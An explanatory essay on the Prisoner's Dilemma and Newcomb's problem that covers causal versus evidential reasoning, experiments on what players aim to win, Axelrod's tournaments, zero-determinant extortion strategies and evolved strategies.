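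The causalist's reasoning is awkward in a different way. She defects against her copy because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, although she knows she cannot get 5 or 0. Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points about replicas. Leslie imagined a universe in two halves, with himself in one and his exact double in the other. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double is certain to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the second throw and considered it as good as causation for getting things done. A causalist could answer that the double "quasi-causes" Leslie's throw in the same sense, and that neither man makes the other do anything.

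### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Hofstadter tried out the dilemma on twenty friends, with prize money from *Scientific American*. Each friend gave him one letter, C or D, which counted as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. He told them that they were all very bright and that they should not "aim to be the winner" but try to get as much money as possible for themselves.

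Fourteen people defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators got $15. Hofstadter had expected most people to cooperate and was dismayed, since everyone would have made more if all twenty had cooperated. But a defector could point out that, given what the others did, she would have made only $18 by cooperating.

Hofstadter complained that even those who cooperated did so for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better with $3 from cooperating than with $10 from defecting. Another friend didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and a third tossed a coin. Gardner said he would defect if he wanted to maximise his money and cooperate if he wanted to maximise his satisfaction. He compared the puzzle to Newcomb's problem, then defected with a sigh. Several players were therefore pursuing something other than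 the money, despite Hofstadter's instructions.

Scott Buresh came close to making Hofstadter's argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. Then he worked out that defecting would earn him about three times as much, and defected. He had used his own mind as a replica of everybody else's, as Lewis suggested one could, but treated their choices as fixed when he made his own.

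A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Hofstadter's Superrationality* suggests, as a compromise, that you think of yourself as choosing for everyone who reasons in this reflexive way, and for nobody else. Suppose k of the twenty players, including you, reason like this and all the others will defect. If your group cooperates, each member gets 3 × (k − 1) dollars, and if it defects, each gets $19. Cooperating is better only if the group has at least eight members. If five of the people outside the group would cooperate anyway, the group needs at least ten. The commenter concluded that defecting was correct among Hofstadter's friends, since hardly any of them reasoned reflexively, but might not be correct among experienced LessWrong readers.

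This makes the right choice depend on how many players share your reasoning, which is hard to find out. Hofstadter's friends had to guess, but programs that can read each other can check, and researchers can tell a language model how similar its partner is.

### Is a partner enough like a predictor?

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objected that being nearly certain that both players will make the same choice isn't enough to create a Newcomb problem. Suppose you are 99% sure that you will defect and, for unrelated reasons, 99% sure that your partner will too. Then you can be about 98% sure that your choices will match. But if you cooperated, you would still expect your partner to defect, so your cooperating would not be a sign that your partner will cooperate. The chance of matching is 99% if you defect and 1% if you cooperate, which averages only 50%.

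Badici accepts that such dilemmas exist but thinks they don't undermine Lewis's argument. Lewis's replica is someone who reasons as you do, and two people can be almost certain to choose alike without reasoning alike. His measure of reliability already accounts for this, because it averages the chance of a match over both choices.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that no game can be both problems. In his view, your partner can stand in for the predictor only if you are highly confident that the two of you are good replicas. But then you can't take seriously the two outcomes in which you choose differently, and a game with only two serious outcomes is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never required such confidence. At a reliability of 50.05%, almost half of all pairs would choose differently, so all four outcomes would remain serious possibilities.

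Mark Walker objected that Bermúdez was assuming that the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. Bermúdez answered in 2015 by distinguishing parametric choices from strategic ones. In a parametric choice, the environment fixes everything except your own act. In a strategic choice, what is best for each player depends on what the others choose. Bermúdez called Newcomb's problem parametric and the Prisoner's Dilemma strategic. Walker replied that this distinction can't justify rejecting Lewis's view.

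Badici disputes Bermúdez's reasons for saying that the predictor isn't a player. Bermúdez says that the predictor in effect knows what you will do, whereas players choose in ignorance. Badici answers that even a very reliable forecast need not be knowledge. Bermúdez also says that your choice determines what the predictor does, so she makes no choice of her own. But your choice doesn't cause her forecast, and she could have made a different one. Finally, Bermúdez says that the predictor has no preferences among the outcomes. Badici replies that someone whose job is to predict must prefer being right.

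The last answer is the weakest, because a predictor who cares only about being right is equally satisfied by correctly predicting one box or two, whereas a prisoner much prefers joint cooperation to joint defection. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, therefore counts a Newcomb problem as a dilemma only if the predictor and the chooser both prefer a correctly predicted choice of one box to a correctly predicted choice of two.

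But Lewis argued the converse, that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem, which doesn't require the partner to have a predictor's motives. The more important difference is that in Newcomb's problem you get your probabilities from the predictor's record, while a prisoner has to get his by working out how his partner reasons, including how she reasons about him. If he knows that she follows CDT, he knows that she will defect, and his own choice gives him no further evidence, so even an evidentialist will defect.

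The philosopher Philip Pettit qualified Lewis's claim in the title of his 1988 paper, *The prisoner's dilemma is an unexploitable Newcomb problem*.

### When people don't know the other player's move

Lewis's comparison is about what people should do, but psychologists have also used it to explain what people actually do. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Thinking through uncertainty*. Many people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

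These choices violate the sure-thing principle, which the two psychologists also discuss in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. Under this principle, if you prefer an option when you know an event has happened, and also when you know it hasn't, you should prefer it when you don't know. They suggest that people violate the principle because their reasons for defecting differ between the two cases. You might defect against a defector to avoid being a sucker, and against a cooperator to collect 5 points. When you don't know which case you are in, neither reason clearly applies, and you may not think through both possibilities.

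Shafir and Tversky interpret Newcomb's problem in the same way. A person might take both boxes if she could see that the opaque one was full or that it was empty, yet take only the opaque box when she couldn't see inside.

An evidentialist would follow this pattern deliberately. She defects once she knows the other player's move, because her choice is then no longer evidence about it, but she may cooperate while she doesn't know. The choices alone therefore can't show whether someone is following EDT or has failed to think the problem through. But *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* reports that people obey the sure-thing principle once they become aware of what they would prefer in each case. A convinced evidentialist would already know that she would defect in either case, and would still cooperate. This finding supports Shafir and Tversky's explanation, but it concerns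 choices under uncertainty in general, so it may not settle the matter for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The results also suggest that many people don't apply a single standard of success. Someone who wanted the highest total for the pair would cooperate in all three situations, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a defector. Someone who wanted to reward good behaviour would at least cooperate with a known cooperator. Many people do neither, and seem to give weight to joint success while the other player's move is unknown, then consider only their own points once they learn it.

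### Playing more than once

Lewis appealed to how common prisoner's dilemmas are in real life, but most real dilemmas recur. *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (Woodward 2006) gives examples such as countries deciding whether to put up trade barriers and rival companies setting prices. Woodward argues that even if taking the $1,000 were right in a single Newcomb problem, it would be a poor guide to these repeated dealings. If you met the predictor many times and she did slightly better than chance, you would end up richer by leaving the $1,000 every time.

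Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses repetition to explain why both camps find their answers so obvious. He accepts Lewis's comparison, treating one-boxing as cooperation, and applies standard results from game theory. He concludes that a player should take both boxes if the game is played once, and one box if it is repeated an indefinite number of times. Nozick's description mentions the predictor's past successes, so readers can imagine either a single game or a repeated one. Schmidt-Petri also thinks the story needs no supernatural predictor. In a symmetric game, two players who both want to maximise their payoffs will behave alike, so it is unsurprising if one seems to have foreseen the other's choice.

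Repetition changes a causalist's answer only if her choice in one round can influence a later forecast. Suppose the predictor always expects you to do what you did last time. Taking both boxes gains you $1,000 in this round but costs you $1 million in the next, so even a causalist takes one box until the final round. If the predictor instead made all her forecasts before you started, one-boxers would still be richer on average, but taking both boxes would add $1,000 in every round, so a causalist would take both every time. Schmidt-Petri may well have explained why one-boxing feels natural to people who are used to dealing with each other repeatedly, but a one-boxer who knows she will play only once still disagrees with him.

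## Whose payoff decides who has won a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Lewis's comparison assumes that each player wants as much as possible for herself. But a player might instead want to finish ahead of her partner, or want the pair to do well, and the best move can depend on her aim.

### One matrix, three scores

With the customary payoffs, here is how each outcome scores for you if you count your own points, your lead over the other player, or the total for the pair:

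| | Your own points | Your lead | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If you count your own points, defection dominates. It also dominates if you count your lead over the other player, because against a cooperator, defecting turns a draw into a lead of 5, and against a defector, it turns a deficit of 5 into a draw. But counting leads makes the game zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both draws, so the players no longer have any reason to prefer 3 points each to 1 point each. If you count both players' combined points, cooperation dominates.

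Hofstadter describes the same kind of rescoring in *Sanity and Survival* (1985). He and Robert Boeninger had invented a game called Undercut, in which each player names a number. Another player, Jon Peterson, looked only at how much more he made than his opponent, which turned Undercut into a zero-sum game.

Amir, Evstigneev and Potapova call a strategy unbeatable if it lets a player win, or at least not lose. Defection is unbeatable because a defector never finishes behind the other player, though she may still finish with little. *The Psychology of Negative Sum Competition in Strategic Interactions* describes a game in which players can act against each other at any time, but doing so reduces their combined money. If both keep doing it, even the supposed winner will probably lose money, whereas both would have kept all their money if neither had started.

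### How much you would have to care

Most people's aims probably fall somewhere between these. Suppose you value your own points fully and each of the other player's points at w. Then w is 0 if you care only about your own points, 1 if you care about the total, and −1 if you care about your lead. Cooperating with a cooperator is better when

3 + 3w > 5, so w must be above 2/3.

Cooperating with a defector is better when

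0 + 5w > 1 + w, so w must be above 1/4.

Cooperating with a defector takes less concern for the other player than cooperating with a cooperator. You lose 1 point and he gains 4 if he defects, whereas you lose 2 and he gains only 3 if he cooperates. Oddly, then, a person who values the other player's points at half her own should defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector.

Many people would rather do the reverse and cooperate only with those who cooperate. No fixed value of w produces this pattern, since w would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/4, but a dislike of unequal results can. If every point of difference between the players bothers you as much as losing half a point, then defecting alone is worth 2.5 to you, less than the 3 you get from joint cooperation. Cooperating alone is worth −2.5, so you still defect against a defector. Two people like this both like joint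 cooperation best, but each needs to be fairly confident that the other will cooperate before doing so.

### Points and utilities

A game theorist would object that payoffs are utilities, which are meant to cover everything a player cares about, including sympathy, guilt and pride. If you care about the total, your utilities are 6, 5, 5 and 2, and a game with those payoffs isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. You cooperate because it gets you more of what you want, which is also why a selfish player defects. On this view, sympathy can't give you a reason to cooperate in a real Prisoner's Dilemma, because the payoffs already include it.

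The objection is correct about how the theory works, but it limits what the theory can tell us about people. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), the economist Ken Binmore discusses revealed preference, a method that infers people's utilities from their choices. Any consistent behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. So if we assign utilities this way, anyone who cooperates has shown that she wasn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no experiment could find a person cooperating in one.

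Binmore thinks that fitting utilities to behaviour is worthwhile only if the fitted utilities then predict what people do in new situations, and he doesn't believe that anyone has managed this with utilities that include concern for others. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt said they had used data from one kind of bargaining game to estimate how strongly people dislike inequality, and had then used the estimates to predict behaviour in other games. Binmore cites Avner Shaked's reply that the bargaining data only narrow the estimates to a range, so choosing particular values requires information that Fehr and Schmidt were not supposed to use.

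Combining utilities raises a further problem, because the scale of each player's utilities is arbitrary. Doubling all of one player's utilities leaves her choices the same but changes the total and the lead. "The highest total" and "the biggest lead" therefore make sense as win conditions when the payoffs are points, dollars or years in prison, but when the payoffs are utilities, they make sense only if we can compare one person's utility with another's.

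### Removing the sympathy

Yudkowsky thinks the usual story about prisoners misleads people because nobody can become truly selfish on request. Even when the other player is a stranger, we aren't entirely happy to get $5 while they get nothing. So in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), he replaces the stranger with an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist in its own universe.

Four billion people have a fatal disease. Only one substance can cure them, and they can get it only by working with the paperclip agent, which can use the same substance to make paperclips. Each side can seize an extra share at the last moment, but this destroys some of it. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again.

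| | The agent cooperates | The agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | no lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

The agent feels no pain, pleasure or sense of betrayal, so hardly anyone will give its paperclips any weight. Most people would really prefer to defect while the agent cooperates, and may even think it the right thing to do. But the dilemma remains, because both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When a reader agreed with defecting, Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said he would defect.

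Lives and paperclips can't sensibly be added or subtracted, so neither the players' combined payoff nor the difference between their payoffs can decide who has won. But even without adding them, joint cooperation is better than joint defection, since it saves another billion people and makes another paperclip.

Causalists and evidentialists also still disagree. A causalist will defect because the agent's choice doesn't depend on hers. If value is proportional to the number of lives saved, an evidentialist will cooperate when she thinks the agent is more than 75% likely to make the same choice. An agent with such alien goals may not reason enough like a human to justify that figure, but its goals don't rule this out, since two players who want different things can reason alike about how to get them.

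### Does tricking the other player count as winning?

A player who tricks her partner into cooperating and then defects wins by her own points, because she gets 5, her best outcome, instead of the 3 she would get if she cooperated too. She also has the biggest possible lead over her partner. She doesn't win by the total, because she gains 2 points while her partner loses 3.

The players can't both succeed at this, because no outcome gives both of them 5. If each tries to trick the other and neither falls for it, both defect and get 1 each. So a method of deception could be excellent for the only person who knows it but poor for two people who use it on each other.

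A more careful player would exploit anyone she could and cooperate with the rest, as long as they would cooperate too. She would get 5 from a gullible partner and might get 3 from someone like herself. To get the 3, each of them has to be able to tell what the other is like and make her own cooperation depend on it, which two prisoners in separate cells usually can't do.

### Experiments on what people are trying to win

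A player who defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma could be trying to get more points or trying to get ahead. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a game in which the two aims call for different moves. The psychologists J. Sayer Minas, Alvin Scodel and their colleagues used such a game, which they called H4, in experiments published in 1960. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) gives its payoffs:

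| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4 each | 1 for you, 3 for the other |
| You defect | 3 for you, 1 for the other | 0 each |

Defecting always lowers your score by 1 point and the other player's by 3. Anyone who wants more points should therefore cooperate, while anyone who wants a bigger lead should defect. In terms of the weight w, defecting makes sense only if w is below −1/3, meaning that taking 3 points from the other player is worth more to you than the point you lose.

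At least one player defected in 72% of plays. If both players were equally likely to defect and chose independently, each would have to defect only about 47% of the time to produce that figure. That is still a lot for a move that always costs the player money. Minas and his colleagues concluded that people's play depended "in good part" on maximising the difference between their own score and the other player's.

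Some players may have misunderstood the game. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* points out that early experiments didn't routinely check whether people understood the payoffs, but argues that the defections were too systematic to dismiss as mistakes.

The essay also describes players who don't want to be ahead but hate being behind. Suppose each point by which you trail bothers you as much as losing a point. Cooperating with a defector is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 you get from joint defection. You would still rather cooperate with a cooperator, so you cooperate only if you think the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. Such players could defect in H4 out of suspicion, without wanting to beat anyone.

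According to *Sharing game*, in 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock found no significant difference in competitiveness between players who could see the other player's running score and players who couldn't. Both players in their game had equal power over the result.

Experimenters can also tell people what to aim for. In 1958, Morton Deutsch gave players cooperative, competitive or individualistic instructions, and tested whether being able to communicate made them more likely to cooperate. Colman (1979), in *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games*, reports that communication made little difference under the first two instructions and tended to increase cooperation only under the individualistic ones. The rescored matrices may explain this. Players who want the highest total will cooperate anyway, and players who want a lead have nothing to agree on, because one player's lead is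 the other's deficit. Players who each want points for themselves have a reason to talk, since both would prefer 3 points to 1.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

A game's name can also suggest its goal to players. The psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested this in *The Name of the Game* (2004). Coconote's *Pre-Read Week 6* (2025), a set of study notes on the paper, describes the design. In the first study, 48 male Stanford undergraduates played seven rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The experimenters called it the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others. Beforehand, assistants who lived in the students' dormitories had predicted who was likely to cooperate and who was likely to defect.

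Players cooperated more in the Community Game, and their reputations didn't predict what they did. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Israeli Air Force pilot trainees, who played five rounds of either the "Bursa Game", named after the stock exchange, or the "Kommuna Game". The name again affected how they played, and their instructors' predictions were inaccurate. In a third study, people asked to predict how players would behave underestimated the effect of the name, even when the researchers pointed out the contrast between the two names.

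Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024) adds that most people who played the Wall Street Game earned fewer points, individually and collectively.

The name may have changed only what players expected, not what they wanted. Coconote reports that players' moves depended on what they thought the other player would do. Over several rounds, even someone who cares only about her own points may cooperate at first if she expects her partner to cooperate in return. A single round would be a better test of players' aims, because if she will never play again, she has no reason to cooperate even if she expects her partner to.

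People can cooperate less when a Prisoner's Dilemma is made more realistic. Colman had 80 people play in pairs in four versions of the game with the same structure. One was an abstract table, two involved winning or keeping money, and the fourth simulated a real-life situation. People cooperated least in the simulation. Colman also asked players how satisfied they were with their results and compared their answers with their payoffs, which gives some idea of whether points were what they cared about. Satisfaction matched payoffs most closely in the simulation and least closely with the abstract table, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

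Binmore doubts that beginners' choices reveal what they care about. Slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory. He thinks the description of the game probably reminds them of a familiar situation, and they follow the social norm that usually applies there. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger saw something similar when she asked Orma villagers in East Africa to contribute to a common pot. Her research assistants immediately called it the "harambee" game, after the Swahili word for village collections to build things such as schools. In real collections, villagers punish people who don't contribute. The experiment had no such punishment, but Ensminger suggested that people contributed generously because the game reminded them of these collections.

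If Binmore is right, people who play the same game repeatedly with new partners should gradually stop following the borrowed norm. He cites two surveys of experiments on contributing to a common pot, which both found that 90% of people end up contributing nothing. He concludes that beginners aren't usefully described as maximising anything, and that experienced players mostly maximise their own money. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, experienced players would also defect if they had learned to care about being ahead. To find out which motive explains their defection, an experimenter would have to see whether people who played H4 many times learned to cooperate.

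## What wins a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma?

When the same two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma, each can respond to the other's earlier moves, which is impossible in a single game. A strategy is a rule for choosing each move from the history so far. It can win by earning the highest total score over all its matches, or by outscoring its opponent in as many matches as possible. These two standards often rank strategies in nearly opposite orders.

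### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to find out how to play the repeated game well. In 1979 he asked researchers who had studied it to send him computer programs to play it, and fourteen entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against a program that cooperated at random half the time. The payoffs were the customary 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Axelrod ranked the programs by their total points. Two programs that always cooperate get 600 points each from a match, and two that always defect get 200 each.

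The winner was the simplest entry, tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, while the random program came last with 276.

Tit for tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 programs. Axelrod had sent the entrants an analysis of the first tournament's results, and this time they didn't know how long the matches would be. The announced rule gave every round a 0.346% chance of being the last. But *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, from 63 to 308 rounds, and used the same five for every pair.

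Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from these results, which Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, summarise as follows:

- Don't be envious, meaning don't try to score more than your opponent.
- Be "nice", meaning don't be the first to defect.
- Reciprocate both cooperation and defection.
- Don't be too clever by scheming to exploit your opponent.

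### Winning without beating anyone

Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. The players' scores in a round differ only if exactly one of them defects, and the defector then gains T − S, or 5 points, on the other. The final gap is therefore 5 points for each additional time one player defected. Tit for tat answers each defection by defecting in the next round, but it can't answer a defection in the last round. So its opponent defects either as often as it does or once more, and the match ends in a draw or with tit for tat 5 points behind.

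Suppose two tit-for-tat players and one player who always defects play each other in 200-round matches, and nobody plays against herself. The defector gets 5 points in the first round of each match and 1 point in each of the other 199.

| | Against a tit-for-tat player | Against the defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tit-for-tat player | 600 | 199 | 799 |
| The defector | 204, twice | | 408 |

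The defector wins both its matches by 204 to 199 and finishes last. The tit-for-tat players win no matches and share first place.

This result depends on who else is playing. If a second defector replaces one of the tit-for-tat players, the defectors finish with 404 points each and the remaining tit-for-tat player with 398, because she has nobody to cooperate with. Two tit-for-tat players can cooperate with each other, and they stay ahead of the defectors until there are 392 defectors.

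The winner also depends on the payoffs. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) suggest in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that tit for tat might not have won Axelrod's tournament if T, R, P and S had been 200, 1, −1 and −200, which still make a Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat doesn't win the three-player example with those payoffs. The defector finishes with 2 points and the tit-for-tat players with −199 each, because a player who cooperates once while the other defects loses as many points as she would gain from 200 rounds of joint cooperation.

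### Ranking Axelrod's programs by matches won

Rapoport and colleagues re-ranked the programs in Axelrod's first tournament by matches won, pointing out that football leagues don't rank teams by the goals they score over a season. Tit for tat came last with no wins. Scott Feld's program, which was 11th on points, came first with 12 wins. The correlation between the two rankings was about −0.10, so they were almost unrelated. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

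This is hardly a fault in tit for tat, since Axelrod had told entrants to collect as many points as they could. But Rapoport and colleagues think that many of the programs were built to win matches, and they found that tit for tat did less well in another format that also counted points. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five and had the three group winners play a final. Across all possible groupings, tit for tat won only 11% of the tournaments, while a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%.

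Tit for tat won the original tournament largely because of two lower-ranked programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers. It scored 597 points against one of them, Leslie Downing's, while the program that finished third overall scored only 158 against it. In the two-stage format, Downing's program rarely won when it reached the final, and it could no longer determine the ranking of the other programs.

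### When the players know which round is last

The second tournament hid the length of the matches because a known last round gives players a reason to defect from the start. In round 200 of 200, the other player has no chance to retaliate, so each player does better by defecting, just as in a single game. In round 199, both players know that the other will defect in round 200 whatever happens, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that joint defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known.

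This argument, known as backward induction, requires each player to be sure that the other will follow it too. Few of Axelrod's entrants applied it to more than the last few rounds. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat tit for tat by 600 to 595, which is the score when a program cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects twice. Defecting twice put it ahead of tit for tat but didn't raise its own score, because it would also have scored 600 by cooperating throughout. It would have scored 602 by defecting only in the last round.

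When the players don't know which round will be the last, the threat of future defection can make cooperation worthwhile. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the present one. Suppose your opponent will cooperate until you defect and will then defect for ever. If you always cooperate, you can expect R points in this round, δR from the next, δ²R from the one after, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If you defect now, you get T, and after that the best you can do is to defect too, for P points a round. Cooperating is at least as good when

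R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

When δ is exactly one half, both choices are worth 6 points on average. Axelrod announced a rule for his second tournament that made δ about 0.997, so entrants had a strong reason to care about later rounds.

Tit for tat needs a slightly higher chance of another round, because a player who has defected can win back its cooperation by cooperating once. Against tit for tat, defecting now and cooperating in the next round, if there is one, gives you 5 points and then 0, while cooperating both times gives you 3 and 3. Cooperating is at least as good only when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3.

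Even a very long match doesn't ensure cooperation. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. No strategy can do as well as possible against every opponent. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that the best first move is to defect against someone who always defects but to cooperate against someone who never forgives a defection, and a player has to make that move before knowing which opponent they face.

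### Extortion

Tit for tat keeps the two players' scores almost equal, whatever its opponent does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can also force the scores into an unequal relation. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, because they found them by choosing probabilities that make a certain determinant equal zero. The extortionate ones enforce the equation

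s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

where s_X is the extortioner's average score per round over a long match, s_Y is her opponent's, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. If χ is 3, then however far her opponent rises above the 1 point that both would get from joint defection, she rises three times as far.

She needs to remember only the previous round. For each of the four things that could have happened in it, she cooperates with a fixed probability. Press and Dyson give one set of probabilities that enforces a factor of 3:

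| Previous round | Her points above 1 | His points above 1 | Hers minus three times his | Chance that she now cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof uses matrices, but a shorter argument shows why the strategy works. After a round in which she cooperated, her chance of cooperating falls from 1 to the figure in the last column. After a round in which she defected, it rises from 0 to that figure. Over a long match, these changes must average zero, because her overall chance of cooperating has to stay between 0 and 1. She has chosen the probabilities so that each change is 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. For example, after joint cooperation the change is 11/13 − 1, which is −4/26. So the fourth column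 must also average zero over the match, which means that her average gain above 1 is three times his. The argument doesn't depend on his strategy, so this result holds however he plays.

He can still decide how much they both get. They average 1 point each if he always defects, but if he always cooperates, he averages about 1.91 and she averages about 3.73, more than the 3 she would get from joint cooperation. An opponent who cares only about his own points and treats her strategy as fixed will therefore end up cooperating fully. Press and Dyson say that she can leave her strategy running unattended. But an opponent who thinks she might change her strategy can refuse to cooperate, losing some points himself, in the hope that she will settle for a smaller share.

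Tit for tat is the case where χ is 1, so both players get the same average. A very large χ leaves her opponent with barely more than 1 point and no reason to cooperate. Extortioners also do badly against each other. If each player's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, both gains must be zero, so they get 1 point each.

The word "dominate" in the paper's title made the result sound more general than it was. In the blog post *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Shulman (2012) complained of hype and misinterpretation. Mathieu and Delahaye observe that always defecting already ensures that no opponent outscores you, and that collecting points is much harder.

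Experiments with people give mixed results. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe 2014), volunteers played against computer programs. Extortionate programs outscored the volunteers, while programs with a generous zero-determinant strategy scored less than the people they played. But people punished extortion, which lowers the extortioner's score as well as their own. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the match was long enough and people knew that they were playing a computer. More than half the extortionate players then averaged more than they would have got from joint cooperation. This is roughly what Press and Dyson would predict, since there is little point in punishing a program that won't change. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining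 when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion also holds out against punishment when the more competitive player earns a bonus.

### Stewart and Plotkin's tournament

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin tested zero-determinant strategies in a tournament of 19 strategies in 2012. Axelrod-Python's *Tournaments*, part of the documentation for a free software library, gives the rankings by average score and by matches won:

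| Strategy | Rank by average score | Rank by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2, a generous zero-determinant strategy | 1st | 16th |
| Generous tit for tat, which sometimes forgives a defection | 2nd | 18th |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 7th | 13th |
| Random | 8th | 8th |
| Hard Joss, a tit for tat that sometimes defects unprovoked | 16th | 4th |
| EXTORT-2, with an extortion factor of 2 | 18th | 2nd |

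The strategy with the highest average score and EXTORT-2 use the same mathematics for opposite ends. EXTORT-2 makes its own gain above 1 point twice its opponent's. From the probabilities that Axelrod-Python lists, ZDGTFT-2 enforces

s_X − 3 = 2(s_Y − 3).

The two players can't average more than 3 points each, and ZDGTFT-2 falls short of 3 by twice as much as its opponent does. It therefore can't finish ahead over a long match, but its opponent loses nothing by cooperating fully, and then both get 3.

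A ranking of 19 strategies still depends heavily on which 19 the organisers chose. When Knight and colleagues later added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, ZDGTFT-2 came first again and tit for tat came fourth. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

### Strategies that learned to win

People designed most of the strategies in these tournaments by hand. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had a computer search for strategies that would score as many points as possible against a large collection of opponents. Their highest-scoring strategy uses a table of 64 responses to choose whether to cooperate or defect, based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. To fill in such a table, the researchers started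 with a set of candidates, kept the ones that scored best, made altered copies of them and repeated this, by default for 500 generations.

They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. The eleven strategies with the highest typical scores had all been trained this way. The best of them averaged 2.955 points a round, and tit for tat never won. The strongest strategies never defected first, but they learned during a match which opponents they could exploit. These strategies had an advantage because the researchers had trained them against many of their tournament opponents.

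None of the fifteen highest scorers was among the fifteen strategies with the most wins. The strategy that always defects won about 162 of its 175 matches, and extortioners also ranked near the top by wins. The strategy with the most points won only about 48 matches. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* found a similar pattern in a tournament of 204 strategies. Those with the most wins behaved like extortioners, while the top scorers exploited weak strategies but didn't extort each other.

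### Surviving in a population

Biologists define winning differently, by how many copies a strategy leaves in later generations. Mathieu and Delahaye start with equal numbers of each strategy, let them all play, and give each strategy descendants in proportion to its score while keeping the population the same size. In one of their tournaments, between 32 strategies that remember only the previous round, always defecting came first, but it didn't last in the evolutionary version. It had scored well by exploiting strategies that always cooperate, and as these died out, the opponents that remained defected in return.

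In a small population, a player can also get ahead by lowering other players' scores. Suppose her success depends on how far her score exceeds the average score of the N − 1 other players. If one of them loses h points, that average falls by h/(N − 1), so she should give each rival's points a weight of −1/(N − 1) relative to her own. In a population of two, the weight is −1 and only her lead matters, as in the zero-sum version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a very large population, the weight is close to zero and she should care only about her own points. In the game H4, defecting lowers a player's own score by 1 point and her opponent's by 3, so it helps her in a population of two or three, makes no difference in a population of four, and hurts her in any larger population.

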